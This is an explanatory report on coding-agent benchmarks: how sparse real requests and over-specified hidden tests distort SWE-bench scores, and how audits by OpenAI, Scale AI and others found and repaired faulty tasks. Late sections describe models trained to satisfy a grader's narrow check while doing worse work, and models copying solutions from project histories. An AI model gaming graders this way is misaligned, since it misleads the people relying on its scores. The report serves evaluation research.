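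Kim and colleagues compared an earlier snapshot of this collection, with 5,851 sessions, to the 1,229 bug reports and feature requests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They used only the first prompt of each session, because these benchmarks give the model a single message. Of those, they kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. They then removed 871, mostly text that software had written or inserted, which left 718 prompts written by real users.

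Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the contents of every prompt and benchmark problem into categories based on GitHub's standard issue forms. Bug reports and feature requests can both contain a problem statement (for a feature request, the feature wanted) and miscellaneous information such as links or dates. Bug reports can also contain the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, and details of the computing environment, and feature requests can also give the motivation for the feature. Of the real prompts, 88% contained a problem statement alone or with only miscellaneous information, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems.

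The table shows how often each additional kind of information appears. The last column comes from an experiment in which the same team varied the request and kept the task fixed.

| Kind of information | Real prompts | Benchmark problems | Average gain in resolve rate from stating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | 8.0 points |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% | No consistent gain |
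| Bug fixes: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% | No consistent gain |
| Bug fixes: other information | 26.9% | 47.8% | No consistent gain |
| Features: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% | 3.4 points |
| Features: other information | 29.6% | 53.4% | No consistent gain |

The wording differs almost as much. Kim and colleagues classed 87% of the real prompts as casual and 94% of the benchmark problems as formal. About half of the real prompts were phrased as commands, while 89% of the benchmark problems used statements to describe a situation.

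Sparse prompts can still be long, because the problem statement may include pasted error messages. The real prompts averaged 1,427 characters, while the averages for four coding benchmarks ranged from 1,672 to 2,776, at most about twice as long. Benchmark requests differ from real ones more in content than in length.

The 88% figure also depends on whose requests count. The prompts that Kim and colleagues removed include 523 plans that Claude Code drafted and the log recorded as the user's first message. They make up a third of the 1,589. Excluding them is right for a study of how people write, but an agent still has to carry out the plans, and they probably contain more detail than typed requests. If the target use is everything the agent receives, the share of sparse requests is likely to be lower than 88%.

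### The same tasks with less information

Benchmarks built directly from real sessions, such as the coding company Cursor's CursorBench, can't isolate the effect of a sparse request, because the task and the project change along with the wording. The earlier *Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, kept the tasks the same and rewrote the requests in the style of real developer messages. But according to Kim and colleagues, each rewrite changed several properties at once, so nobody could tell which one had changed the score.

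Kim and colleagues therefore varied one property at a time. They chose benchmark problems that contained every kind of information, sometimes after adding environment details from the test system. GPT-5.4 divided each text into its parts without rewriting them, then rephrased the parts casually while leaving code and error messages intact. After quality checks, 381 *task families* remained. All versions in a family share the same repository, hidden tests and *gold patch*, the original human-written change used as the reference solution. For the main comparison, about 73% of the tasks received only a problem statement and the rest also received other information, to match the real prompts.

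Seven models attempted the original and sparse versions of each task three times, and all seven did worse on the sparse versions. Their resolve rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with drops ranging from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for features (3.7 points). None of the seven was among the strongest coding models of the time, and a stronger model might be better at inferring what a sparse request omits.

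MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second on the sparse requests, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the other models kept their order. The three had scored within one point of each other on the detailed requests, and MiMo led Qwen by half a point on the sparse ones. Kim and colleagues tested the shift between MiMo and Qwen and got a p-value of 0.04. Seven models form 21 pairs, so a p-value that low for one selected pair could easily arise by chance. The experiment shows that detailed requests can't determine which of two models with close scores is better, but it is weak evidence that they favor the wrong one.

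Kim and colleagues ran four of the models on versions of the requests with progressively less information to find out which information mattered. Casual wording that kept all the information made no difference to average scores on bug fixes and lowered them by 1.8 points on feature requests. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. For bug fixes, removing the other information, the environment and the steps to reproduce lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by a further 8.0 points, and every model lost at least 7. Including the motivation raised scores on feature requests, but the effect was statistically significant for only one of the four models.

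These results suggest that testers don't need to change the formal wording of benchmark requests. A casual paraphrase with the same content would make a test look more realistic but hardly change the scores. The information that users tend to leave out of their requests needs more attention, above all the desired behaviour.

### Requests that unfold over a conversation

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed 4,782 sessions of software engineers working with an agent, using data from JetBrains, a maker of programming editors. Half of the sessions had only one message. The team focused on the 33% with three or more because these show what single-message benchmarks leave out.

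A language model sorted about 14,000 user messages from engineers into 16 types. New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of SWE-bench Pro but 44.8% of the engineers' messages. Their other messages included requests to explain code, plan a change, review it or run a command. The engineers also switched between types within a session, for example from a feature request to a question about existing behaviour, then to a plan and a review.

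The classification is rough. When Slinko and colleagues had three models label the same 100 sessions, pairs of models agreed on 76.1% of the labels on average, and there was no human-labelled set to check them against. The two research teams also classify SWE-bench Pro differently. Slinko and colleagues count 54.7% of its tasks as features and 39.1% as bug fixes, while Kim and colleagues, who looked only at the problem statements, count 43.2% as features and 56.5% as bug fixes. Both teams find that the benchmark contains little else, so that finding is more reliable than either team's split between features and bug fixes.

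Slinko and colleagues then applied the same classifier to SWE-chat and two other public collections, SpecStory and DataClaw. Requests to run something dominated DataClaw, while SWE-chat had large shares of both running and planning requests. SpecStory was the closest to the JetBrains sessions but had a larger share of planning. In samples of 1,000 sessions from each public collection, 52% to 70% had at least three messages, compared with 33% at JetBrains. Request length seems to vary even more. First messages at JetBrains averaged 31 words, while SWE-chat prompts ran to 1,427 characters, or roughly 240 words, although that figure covers only coding requests and includes pasted text.

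Slinko and colleagues conclude from these differences that no single distribution of interactions is realistic for every coding agent. A test that closely copies SWE-chat could still represent JetBrains users badly. They want benchmark makers to name a user population, measure its sessions and date the measurement.

### The TaskFlow Alignment Score

To measure how closely a benchmark's conversations match those of a target population, Slinko and colleagues compare three distributions: the number of messages per session (L), the types of request (T), and the transitions from one type to the next (R). For each component k, let P be the distribution in the target population and Q the distribution in the benchmark. The component score is:

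S_k = 1 − JSD(P, Q)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

It equals 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The TaskFlow Alignment Score (TFAS) is the geometric mean of the three component scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

TFAS = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

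Suppose half of the target population's messages are bug fixes and half are questions, while the benchmark contains only bug fixes. The midpoint is then 75% bug fixes and 25% questions, the divergence is 0.31, and S_T is 0.69, even though the benchmark leaves out half of what users ask. The score is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a benchmark than as an absolute grade.

Because the score is a geometric mean, it is zero whenever any component is zero. The original SWE-bench Pro scores 0 against the longer JetBrains sessions because each of its tasks has one message, while those sessions all have at least three. Dividing each task into three messages raises the score to 59.6. Adding questions about the project's code, in numbers and positions chosen to maximise the score, raises it to 77.8.

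None of the three components measures how much information a message carries or how a user would phrase it. A benchmark could score 100 even if every message were over-specified, so its designers would still need a comparison like Kim and colleagues'.

### Splitting a request and shortening it

Slinko and colleagues also tested whether spreading a request over several messages makes a task harder. A language model split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three successive messages. It had to keep every requirement, add none, and write each message so that the agent could act on it immediately. Four models then attempted the single-message and three-message versions three times each.

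Splitting each task into three parts roughly doubled the cost per task. Resolve rates rose for some models and fell for others, but most of these changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same version. Slinko and colleagues did no significance tests, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. They also sent the three rewritten parts together in one message to check whether the rewriting itself had changed the task, but they ran this control only once for each of three models.

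Removing information lowered the resolve rate of every model that Kim and colleagues tested, while spreading the same information over several messages had no consistent effect. The two experiments used the same basic agent software and some of the same tasks, but no model appeared in both. The comparison still suggests that when a first message is sparse, the missing information harms performance more than the extra turns do.

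As Slinko and colleagues acknowledge, Laban and colleagues had earlier found that revealing short programming exercises piece by piece consistently changed performance. The newer experiment may have produced a different result because each message was complete enough to act on, so the agent seldom had to guess what would come next. The messages also followed a fixed script, so the second arrived regardless of how well the agent had handled the first. A real user would have reacted to the result.

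The higher cost matters even if the resolve rate stays the same. A company that uses single-message results to budget for an agent could set aside only half of what it will spend if its developers give the same instructions in steps.

### Whether detailed requests overstate ability

Kim and colleagues conclude that the usual leaderboard scores overstate performance on realistic requests. This follows only if the hidden tests are as fair for the shortened requests as for the originals. The tests stay the same when a request is shortened, so they may still check for behaviour that the request no longer mentions.

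In one of the team's examples of a realistic request, a user complains that the program crashes on empty input and tells the agent to fix it. This is an *underspecified request*, one that allows several reasonable readings or solutions. The agent could make the program return an empty result or show a clear error message. Suppose the original request had asked for the error message, but that sentence was deleted. Tests for the error message would then reject the empty result. This would be the right outcome for a user who needed the message, but a false rejection for a user who only wanted the crash to stop.

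Kim and colleagues prepared the SWE-bench Pro tasks, which make up at least 45% of the 381 tasks, in a way that makes false rejections more likely. Before dividing the text into kinds of information, they merged the problem statement with the "Requirements", which state what the tests will check. Removing the desired behaviour from a bug report could therefore remove an explicit description of the tests. In feature requests, the desired behaviour counts as part of the problem statement and stays in, which may be one reason why features lost less than bug fixes.

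The false rejections could account for the whole loss without being very common. On bug fixes, the seven models averaged 52.9% with the original requests and 43.8% with the sparse ones. Suppose the tests never accept a bad fix and make no mistakes on the original requests, and the models' fixes satisfy users equally often in both versions. The true success rate is then 52.9% in both. By the earlier formula, the graded rate on the sparse requests would fall to 43.8% if the tests rejected 17% of the good fixes.

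This calculation gives an upper limit on the grader's role, but the true share is unknown. The 8-point gain from stating the desired behaviour doesn't establish it, because that statement helps an agent both to satisfy the user and to pass the tests. Someone would have to read the rejected changes and judge whether a user who sent the sparse request would accept them.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has an extreme example of a grader that enforces unstated rules. The benchmark includes seven versions of 48 computer tasks, one with full instructions and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The grader applies the full version's rules to all seven. It checks separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the restrictions, and success requires both.

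One of the tasks is to find times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The full request forbids the agent to open certain protected profiles. The version without constraints drops this ban and encourages the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful. Across all 48 tasks, agents completed 77.0% of their runs with full instructions and 77.5% without stated constraints, but their success rate fell from 76.5% with full instructions to zero without the constraints. The agents finished just as much work and had no way of knowing which rules applied, so the success rates alone would make them look far less capable than they were.

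The experiments could also understate the loss from sparse requests, because SWE-bench uses well-known public projects and a model may remember enough about them to fill the gaps. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, describe how Qwen 3 Coder received a vague summary of an issue about two-digit years. It recalled the relevant technical standards and chose the correct rule without exploring much of the code. They suspect that such correct assumptions inflate its results. A model would have less to remember about a company's private code.

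The 6.4-point drop is therefore good evidence that models score lower on sparse first messages than on detailed issues under the same tests. It is a poor estimate of how much benchmarks overstate the models' usefulness, because false rejections inflate the drop and the models' familiarity with the projects may reduce it. Hidden tests also have defects even with the original requests, which are a separate source of error.

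### When the agent can ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues let agents ask about unclear requests, as a developer might ask a colleague. They used all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, usually in three settings. In the first, the agent received the full issue. In the second, it received a summary that GPT-4o had written to leave out the important details. In the third, it received the summary and could question GPT-4o, which played the user and had the full issue. The hidden tests were the same in each setting, so an agent in the third could find out what the tests required by asking good questions.

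Models recovered much of the lost performance by asking questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the resolve rate it had with full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. The largest relative improvement over working from the summary alone was 74%.

The models in this experiment are old by now, and the summaries deliberately left out a lot of detail. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally vague issues contained more code, error messages and other specifics than the summaries did. The simulated user was also unusually well informed, because it knew which files needed changing. This probably mattered little for the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4, which obtained file locations on only 12% of the issues.

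The agents in the question setting had instructions to ask questions, and without those instructions the models almost never did. In a separate test, the agents received either a full issue or a summary and had to decide whether to ask. When the instructions stressed that success depended on having all the details, Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice 89% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it. A benchmark that forces every agent to ask would hide this difference.

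Huang and colleagues let agents choose whether to ask but didn't reply to their questions. They estimated the value of a reply from the same agent's results on the fully specified version of the task. Let C be 1 if the agent asked a question in a run and 0 if it didn't, J its observed success (1 or 0), and F its average success with full instructions. The estimated success after clarification is:

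J′ = (1 − C)J + CF

The estimate gives each run in which the agent asked a question the average result for full instructions, and leaves the other runs unchanged. By this estimate, clarification would raise success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent given the name of an input file but no task can easily see that something is missing. In the meeting task, nothing in the request hints at the missing ban, so the agent has no reason to ask.

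The estimate assumes that the user answers completely and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. It also depends on the *harness*, the software that manages a model's tools and context. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses, so a clarification score reflects both the model and the harness.

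In real coding sessions, users supply most of the missing information by correcting the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users objected to or corrected its work after roughly 46% of their prompts. A test that lets agents ask questions but never shows the user an intermediate result leaves out the more common way users clarify a vague request.

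Wang and colleagues built such corrections into Asuka-Bench, a set of 50 web-design tasks. The agent receives a vague request, such as one for a shopping site with a product list, a cart and user accounts, while the grader has a detailed specification. Another AI agent tries out the finished site in a browser, and a language model playing the user describes the failures. In one of the two agent frameworks tested, GPT-5.4 passed 56.6% of the checks (weighted by difficulty) on its first attempt, 82.1% after one round of feedback and 90.1% after two.

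Much of the first-round failure therefore came from requirements that the agent could meet once it knew about them. But the simulated user's comments come from the same hidden checks that determine the score, while a real customer might not notice that a shop accepts orders for sold-out products. A real customer would also have to spend time inspecting the site and writing the comments, and the pass rate doesn't account for that time.

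## Tests that reject correct work

Hidden tests can reject a change that fixes the problem even when the coding agent received the full, original issue. Most of the measured cases come from SWE-bench and its successors, whose makers took the tests from each project's history instead of writing them for the benchmark.

### How an issue becomes a benchmark task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started with about 90,000 *pull requests* (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each change, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. The model starts from the code before the fix, and its change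 must pass the tests that the original fix made pass, along with others (a median of 51) that check whether existing features still work.

This procedure shows that the tests reject the unrepaired code and accept the original fix, but it doesn't check whether they accept a different correct fix. A model can pass with a different solution only if the original developer's tests allow it, although Jimenez and colleagues counted the freedom to write such solutions as a strength of the benchmark.

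Developers have little reason to make their tests accept other correct implementations, because they write them for one particular change. The tests can call that change's functions by name and compare its messages word for word. This does no harm within the project, where the tests run only on that code and later versions of it.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` option and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to phase the option out, and the test requires a warning with their exact wording, including two version numbers. They settled on that wording in a discussion the agent can't see. An agent that made the option work would fix the reported problem but fail the test.

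OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks. Three developers rated each candidate task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% in all. These shares are probably too high, because one developer's objection was enough. Still, GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from easier tasks.

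### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

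The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests enforced details of the solution that the issue did not state, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the issue did not mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one cause of repeated failure, so faulty tasks are probably more common in this sample than in the whole benchmark. The audit found faults in 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the 500 in Verified. The true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited tasks are also faulty.

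One of the faulty tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`. The test file begins by importing that function, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A change that produces the right diagrams with a differently named function fails before any test runs, because Python stops at the missing import.

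A single name missing from the specification can be just as damaging in other benchmarks. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) studied SWE-Milestone, which also takes its tests from existing projects. Ding withheld one unstated name at a time from reference solutions, and in 126 of 128 cases the tests for that part of the project no longer compiled.

In a task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the tests cover problems that the task description omits. The function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. Models are asked to fix only one bug, in which the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request also fixed two other reported problems in the function, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests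 for the other two problems.

The sympy task would be fair if its description included the other two reports. To be fair, the pylint task's description would have to specify the name of an internal function, which a user asking for better diagrams would have no reason to do.

### Over-specified tests across a whole benchmark

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) screened every task in Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro. They gave two language models from different companies each task's request and tests, without the original fix, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as over-specified if both models answered no. On 206 tasks that earlier human reviews and agent results had sorted, this method caught 89% of the over-specified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro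 (35%).

The 23% is higher than OpenAI's 16% partly because a test can be over-specified without rejecting much correct work. If nearly all agents happen to choose the error message the test requires, few lose a point. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 5% of the tasks solved by at least 90% of the 30 best public submissions, compared with 85% of the tasks solved by none of them.

Those submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty. To check whether the rejected changes were correct, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the unstated requirements in the tests. They then regraded 2,186 changes that had failed only the tests for the issue itself, and 61% passed. One issue is a request for pylint to follow a standard that puts a program's data in the folder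 `~/.local/share`, but the original test accepts only the cache folder. All 30 submissions failed that test and passed the loosened one.

Some of the 61% are probably bad fixes, because looser tests also let more bad work through. The new pylint test would accept the folder `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed changes then passed. Most of the newly passing changes they inspected fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related case.

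If every newly passing change on a flagged task counted as correct, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points, which is an upper limit. Rescoring this way would also change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, but only 43 tasks separated the first from the thirtieth, so small differences in the gains are enough to reorder them.

Rankings may be more reliable when the systems are less closely matched. A quarter of SWE-Milestone's 98 milestones have tests that depend on an unstated name or path, and agents failed the affected parts in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem. Yet the overall ranking held up when Ding removed the affected tests.

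Training data has the same fault. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection that developers use to train coding agents. It counts a test as too strict only if the test rejected an alternative fix that a model had written and run. This happened in 1,091 tasks, and two families of models agreed on 963 of them. An agent that trains on such tasks gets no credit for some correct work and is rewarded for guessing the original developer's choices.

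### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) designed it to be harder, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. They took its 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from pairs of consecutive versions of a project.

The tests again came from the original change, and people removed the irrelevant and overly broad ones. People also wrote the requests, because developers often describe a change in only a few words. One task began as "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)" with no description, and a writer expanded it into a full issue with steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour. The writers also used the tests and the gold patch to write the list of requirements that comes with each task.

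In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. In one review, AI agents with access to the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

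Besides strict tests and missing requirements, OpenAI found misleading requests and tests so weak that incomplete work passes. A few tests require the wrong behaviour. *swe bench pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, describes one such task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers had mistakenly made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and later corrected it. The benchmark kept the tests from the faulty version, which expect "false" when the program checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4.

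### Scores above the apparent ceiling

Even if about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score above 70%. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% means 587 solved tasks. A model that solved all 531 tasks that the agent-assisted review did not judge broken would still have to solve 56 of the 200 broken ones to reach that score. By the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, it would have to solve 105 of them.

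A model can pass many broken tasks because some of them are too easy. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let users register with an invitation and no email address. According to *swe bench pro is even worse*, both of the task's tests supply an email address, so they never check the new feature. On 9.4% of the public tasks, or about 69, the engineers' most common complaint was weak tests. A model that passed all of those would still need to pass 36 tasks with some other main fault.

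A model can also pass an over-specified test by guessing the unstated detail from the style of the surrounding code or by remembering it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web framework, had added that parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. An equally able model that was not trained on the project's release notes would probably score lower on such a task.

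"Broken" therefore means that a task's result is a poor guide to whether the model did the work. The test may reject correct work or accept incorrect work, so subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% does not give the highest possible score, and adding that share to a model's score does not correct the score.

### The makers' repair

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, released a revised version in October 2026. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. They assigned each repaired or discarded task to one category, based on its main repair or the reason for discarding it.

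| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | False rejection |
| Request contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | False rejection |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | False rejection |
| Request gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task too easy |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | False acceptance |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

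Dan and colleagues counted a task as repaired if they had changed any of its own files, so their total of 480 tasks, or 66%, is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. In 223 cases they changed only the grading files, for example to make the grader run the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests.

One unstated requirement involved a program that scans the applications on a Mac. Under the request, the program should use the folder's name when it can't read an application's name. Agents did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent had solved the task until Dan and colleagues added to the request that the ".app" ending should be removed. All five systems they compared then solved it. Of the 18 tasks they looked at that every agent had failed before the requests were repaired, all the frontier systems now solve 15.

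The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, solves 99.4% of the revised benchmark. This fits the view that most of the strongest models' earlier failures came from faults in the tasks. But the added text gives agents more help, and the models may have seen the public fixes in training, so the score doesn't show how many of those failures were really correct work.

### Short requests and fixed tests

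Dan and colleagues kept the hidden tests almost unchanged and added the missing information to the requests. The same problem affects any benchmark with fixed tests, because a short, realistic request has many correct answers and a test based on one of them will reject some of the others. The benchmark's author can prevent this by adding requirements until only answers that pass count as correct, but then the request contains things no user would say.

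Tests can reject changes that satisfy the request (false rejections) or pass changes that don't (false acceptances). Adding requirements to the request can reduce false rejections because fewer changes then satisfy it. Loosening the tests can also reduce them and keeps the request short, but it risks accepting bad work, such as the `/tmp/pylint` folder.

A task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how detailed the added requirements can be. The task is to make the catalogue look up books in Google Books when its usual sources have no data. The requirements specify the function that should do this, the list that must contain the new source, and the full web address for storing the data, including its parameters. An agent would have little chance of choosing all of these details correctly on its own.

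Deng and colleagues measured how much the additional text matters by removing it. With only the problem statement, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. However, the requirements also tell an agent what to build, so some of the rejected work was probably incomplete. If narrow tests explained the whole drop, they would be rejecting about two-thirds of the good work that models did from the shorter requests.

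According to *swe bench pro is even worse*, the requirements that benchmark authors add to a request often include details of the original solution that no test checks, which makes the request less realistic without making the grading fairer. For the revised version, Dan and colleagues required each request to state every behaviour that the tests check and to leave out how the original developer produced it. They discarded any task with a test that depended on how the original code was written, because stating that detail would have given away the solution. This rule makes the remaining tasks fairer, but it also favours work whose results are easy to specify in advance.

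The dilemma is mild for some requests. One issue in Verified reports that sympy's `kernS` function crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, so a correct fix passes however the developer wrote it. This works because the user named an existing function and gave an input with one right answer. A request for a new feature rarely does both, since the function may not exist yet.

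How designers write the requests also matters. In four more benchmarks, Ding found hidden requirements in a third or more of the tasks when the requests were release notes or AI-written summaries, but in almost none when the designers had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. A person or an AI agent who judges each solution individually can accept unexpected names and designs, although these graders also make mistakes.

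### Conflicts of interest and audit trails

OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks it audited. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news report published two days after the retraction, notes that rival model Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI. Its headline relays the accusation that OpenAI was a sore loser who wanted to change the exam.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. Without the verdicts, outsiders can't check the individual judgements or calculate whether removing the broken tasks would help OpenAI's models more than its rivals'. OpenAI did publish its reviewers' ratings for Verified in 2024.

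The conflict of interest is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's exact percentages, but others have confirmed that the faults exist. The LessWrong post criticised SWE-bench Pro almost five months before OpenAI did. Scale AI found faults in many of the tasks, even though it had a commercial reason to defend its benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu's figures are close to OpenAI's, although they checked their method partly against ratings OpenAI published in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for a different reason, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

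The repairs did not put OpenAI ahead either. Its best model, GPT-6 Astra, comes fourth on the revised benchmark with 96.9%, behind two Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Dan and colleagues did not test Grok, so their results can't settle the accusation in the Sina report.

Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail" as a general rule. Every published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did about leaked solutions and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a second score for that part.

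The rule would be inexpensive to follow for public benchmarks, and listing the faulty tasks would reveal little because the tasks are already public. Aggarwal and Hu spent only $94 to have their two models judge all the tasks in their study. Human checking is more expensive. In Dan and colleagues' audits, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks. Ganhotra wants companies to follow the same rule for the internal benchmarks they cite when launching models. Unless an outside reviewer had access to those tasks, readers would have to trust the company about both the audit and the score.

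## High scores without useful work

Hidden tests can also pass work that a user would reject. OpenAI found tests in SWE-bench Pro that let incomplete changes through, and the NodeBB tests never check the invitation feature that the task asks for. This can happen without any gaming, when the test's author leaves out something users need and the model happens to leave it out too. The test's omission matters more once developers train models on the score or use it to choose between them, because both practices favour whatever the test accepts, including work that exploits the omission.

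### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. Similarly, benchmark scores and usefulness may rise together across existing models, but the link can weaken when developers start working to raise the scores.

The earlier formula for the graded success rate shows how. Subtracting the true success rate, u, from both sides gives the grading error:

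s − u = (1 − u)a − ur

Here a is the share of inadequate work that the grader accepts, and r is the share of correct work that it rejects. Because a depends on both the grader and the kind of inadequate work the model submits, a model can raise a, and with it the score, without any change to the grader.

Suppose the invented customer-support benchmark grades replies to legal complaints by checking only that they cite the complaints procedure and give a date for a decision. The original assistant handles 40% of complaints properly, and the grader also accepts half of its inadequate replies, so its graded rate is 70%. The developer then trains a new version to pass this check. Almost every reply now contains both items, and the grader accepts 95% of the inadequate ones. The new version is also worse at reading the complaint and handles only 35% properly. Its graded rate is 97%, so the gap between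 the graded rate and the true rate has grown from 30 percentage points to 62.

Choosing between models by score can have a similar effect, even if none of them were trained on the grader. If a developer makes twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, that version will tend to have a large grading error in its favor as well as real ability.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency whose strength depends on the grader. If a grader rejects nearly all the inadequate work a model could produce, the main way to raise the score is to do better work. It is therefore worth measuring how much inadequate work the grader accepts before asking who has exploited it.

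### METR's study of project maintainers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the omission in SWE-bench Verified in March 2026. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the hidden tests, and 47 of the original human changes. METR did not tell them which changes were AI-written. For each change, they decided whether they would merge it (add it to the project) or ask for more work.

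The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although the projects had already merged all of them. To allow for this noise in the reviews, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

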